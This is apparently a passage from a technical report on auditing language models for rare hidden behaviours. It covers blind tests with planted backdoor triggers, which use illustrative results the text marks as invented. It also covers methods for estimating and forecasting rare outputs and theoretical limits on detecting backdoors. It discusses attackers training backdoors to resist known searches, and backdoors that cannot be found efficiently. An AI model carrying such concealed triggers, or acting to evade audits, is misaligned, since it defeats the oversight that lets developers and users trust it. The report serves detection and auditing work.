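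4. The teams plot the share recovered against frequency.

The table shows invented results for ten mechanisms at each of four frequencies.

| Mechanism fires once in | Found | Share recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 10 million tokens | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 1 billion tokens | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |

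With ten cases, even a perfect score is compatible with a search that misses three mechanisms in ten. A search would have to find 29 out of 29 to show with 95 per cent confidence that it finds at least 90 per cent of mechanisms. The intervals also depend on the cases being independent. If the first team planted all the mechanisms in the same way, the search may tend to find or miss them together, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

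Power determines how far a negative result should change the auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10 per cent belief that the model has a hidden trigger that fires once in 10 million tokens. If the search has 80 per cent power and finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

Given the interval in the table, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 6 per cent. For a trigger that fires once in a billion tokens, the search may have no power at all, and the probability would then stay at 10 per cent.

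### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

Planted mechanisms are probably easier to find than most natural ones. A typical planted backdoor responds to a fixed phrase, has a large effect on the output, and often comes from a narrow fine-tune. A mechanism from ordinary pretraining might respond to an idea instead of a phrase, have a small effect, and share most of its weights with other mechanisms. But a skilled attacker can train a backdoor to resist known searches.

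The first team can reduce the mismatch by varying the triggers, effects and training methods. It can also include some natural cases, such as obscure facts that the model can recall. Counting how often each fact appears in a corpus gives a rough frequency, and the second team's findings show whether the search recovered that fact. However, a search that finds facts well may still be poor at finding conditional behaviours.

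### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low-probability estimation aims to give a probability for an event too rare to appear in the available samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction.

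For each model and kind of prompt, the study ran about 4.3 billion prompts to measure the true probabilities of output tokens, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the selected token.

Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change:

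$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of prompt $x$ under the original and new distributions, and the last factor is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a word appears in one prompt in a million and always causes the event. If the auditor puts it in half the prompts, each event counts as $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million. Half the samples show the event, so the average is one in a million, which is correct. An auditor who doesn't discover the word will probably get an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find useful tokens, so flat gradients are a problem here too.

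Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model produces a chosen token without finding an example. The better of its two versions splits each final activation vector into a part along a direction that favours the token and a part containing everything else. It then combines every part of the first kind with every part of the second, which makes about 4.3 billion artificial vectors from 65,536 real ones. The estimate is the fraction of these artificial vectors that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

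Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. The scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in a real audit, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. The rarest of those true probabilities are also only rough estimates, since a one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

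Extrapolation could still be better when examples are very hard to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest events as zero, while the extrapolation method tends to overestimate it. They propose breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those remaining passes each later threshold, six steps reach a probability of one in a million.

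Their method had less bias than the earlier extrapolation in the one- and four-layer models and about the same bias in the two-layer model. The earlier extrapolation could still score better when underestimates were penalised heavily. In an audit for catastrophic behaviour, overestimating is usually safer than underestimating.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar series of steps to whole replies, without access to the model's internals. They estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so they present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

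### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since turned to estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a known distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes the distribution's averages, correlations and higher-order statistics.

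In tests on small feed-forward networks with random weights, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. At that frequency, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing that the probability is zero.

Auditors can't yet use this method on a trained language model, because training creates structure that the method doesn't track. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests that the method would need extra "advice" about which structure matters. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this problem. In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its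 work obsolete. Those goals include making such estimates for trained models.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from a smaller test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from prompts that seem safe by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour. A prompt that has never produced a bad reply can still have a probability of one in a million. If the behaviour is a specific reply, the model's token probabilities give this probability directly.

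Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the method assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimates the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose $Q$ is $10^{-6}$ for one prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further factor of ten, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.2 and 1.7 per cent, so a model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 prompts could plausibly fail in a deployment a hundred times larger.

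The team tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances as prompts. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

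These are good results for predicting up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. But the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source and the risk rises smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. A backdoor with an exact trigger may break the second assumption. If it has no effect on prompts without the trigger, even the ten highest values contain no sign of it.

### Theoretical limits on detection

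*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a game. The players use functions from an agreed class, each of which outputs 0 or 1 for every input.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function $f$.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
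4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The defender can see the function's full description and test it on further random inputs. With unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of success is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is.

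Reliable detection is therefore possible when $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game, unlike in dictionary training. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers. If the backdoor affects few enough inputs, most of these samples miss it, and the new functions usually give the normal answer on the trigger. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on an input, that is evidence of a backdoor.

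This guarantee is hard to apply to a large network. If $d$ were about equal to the number of parameters, the guarantee for an 8-billion-parameter model would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion. This comparison is rough because language models do more than answer 0 or 1. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

Efficient detection is possible for some simpler classes, including every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Decision trees, which compute an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, have an especially quick test when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the questions the tree uses on the suspect input. If both the normal and backdoored trees used only a few questions on the trigger, they would also disagree on many other inputs, which the rules forbid. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at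 most about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 30 or more questions, so an input that does is suspicious.

No efficient search can rule out rarely active mechanisms in every network, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some planted backdoors provably cannot be found efficiently, even by a defender with the complete model.

It is unclear how much either result applies to mechanisms that form during ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce the kind of backdoor in their impossibility proof, although a trained network could still be hard to understand in a less formal sense. A developer can also study the training data and watch a mechanism form, which the game doesn't allow. ARC plans to monitor training partly for this reason.

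The encouraging result depends on a randomly chosen trigger, but a natural mechanism's trigger depends on the data and the network's design. If the defender learns a new function in a similar way, that function could acquire the same mechanism. For now, a blind test with varied planted mechanisms is better evidence about a particular search than either theorem.

### A statement an auditor could defend

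A negative result should specify the behaviour, the data and the conditions under which the claim holds. Here is an example for an audit that looked for unrequested changes of language, using the invented power results above:

> We tested the model on one million conversations chosen at random from its use in October, sampled one reply to each, and found no unrequested change of language. Our classifier catches about 90 per cent of such changes. If future conversations resemble those in October, we are 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3.4 in a million will contain one, so a billion conversations could still contain about 3,300. This limit does not apply to people who choose inputs in order to cause the behaviour. To look for hidden triggers, we also trained a dictionary, selected suspicious latents and searched for inputs that activate them. We found no trigger. In a blind test, the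 same procedure found 8 of 10 planted triggers that fire once in 10 million tokens (95 per cent interval: 44 to 97 per cent), 3 of 10 that fire once in 100 million (7 to 65 per cent), and none of 10 that fire once in a billion (0 to 31 per cent). All the planted triggers were fixed phrases that we added by fine-tuning. We have not measured how well the search finds triggers that are based on ideas, learned in pretraining, or designed by an attacker to avoid detection, and we do not conclude that the model has no hidden trigger.
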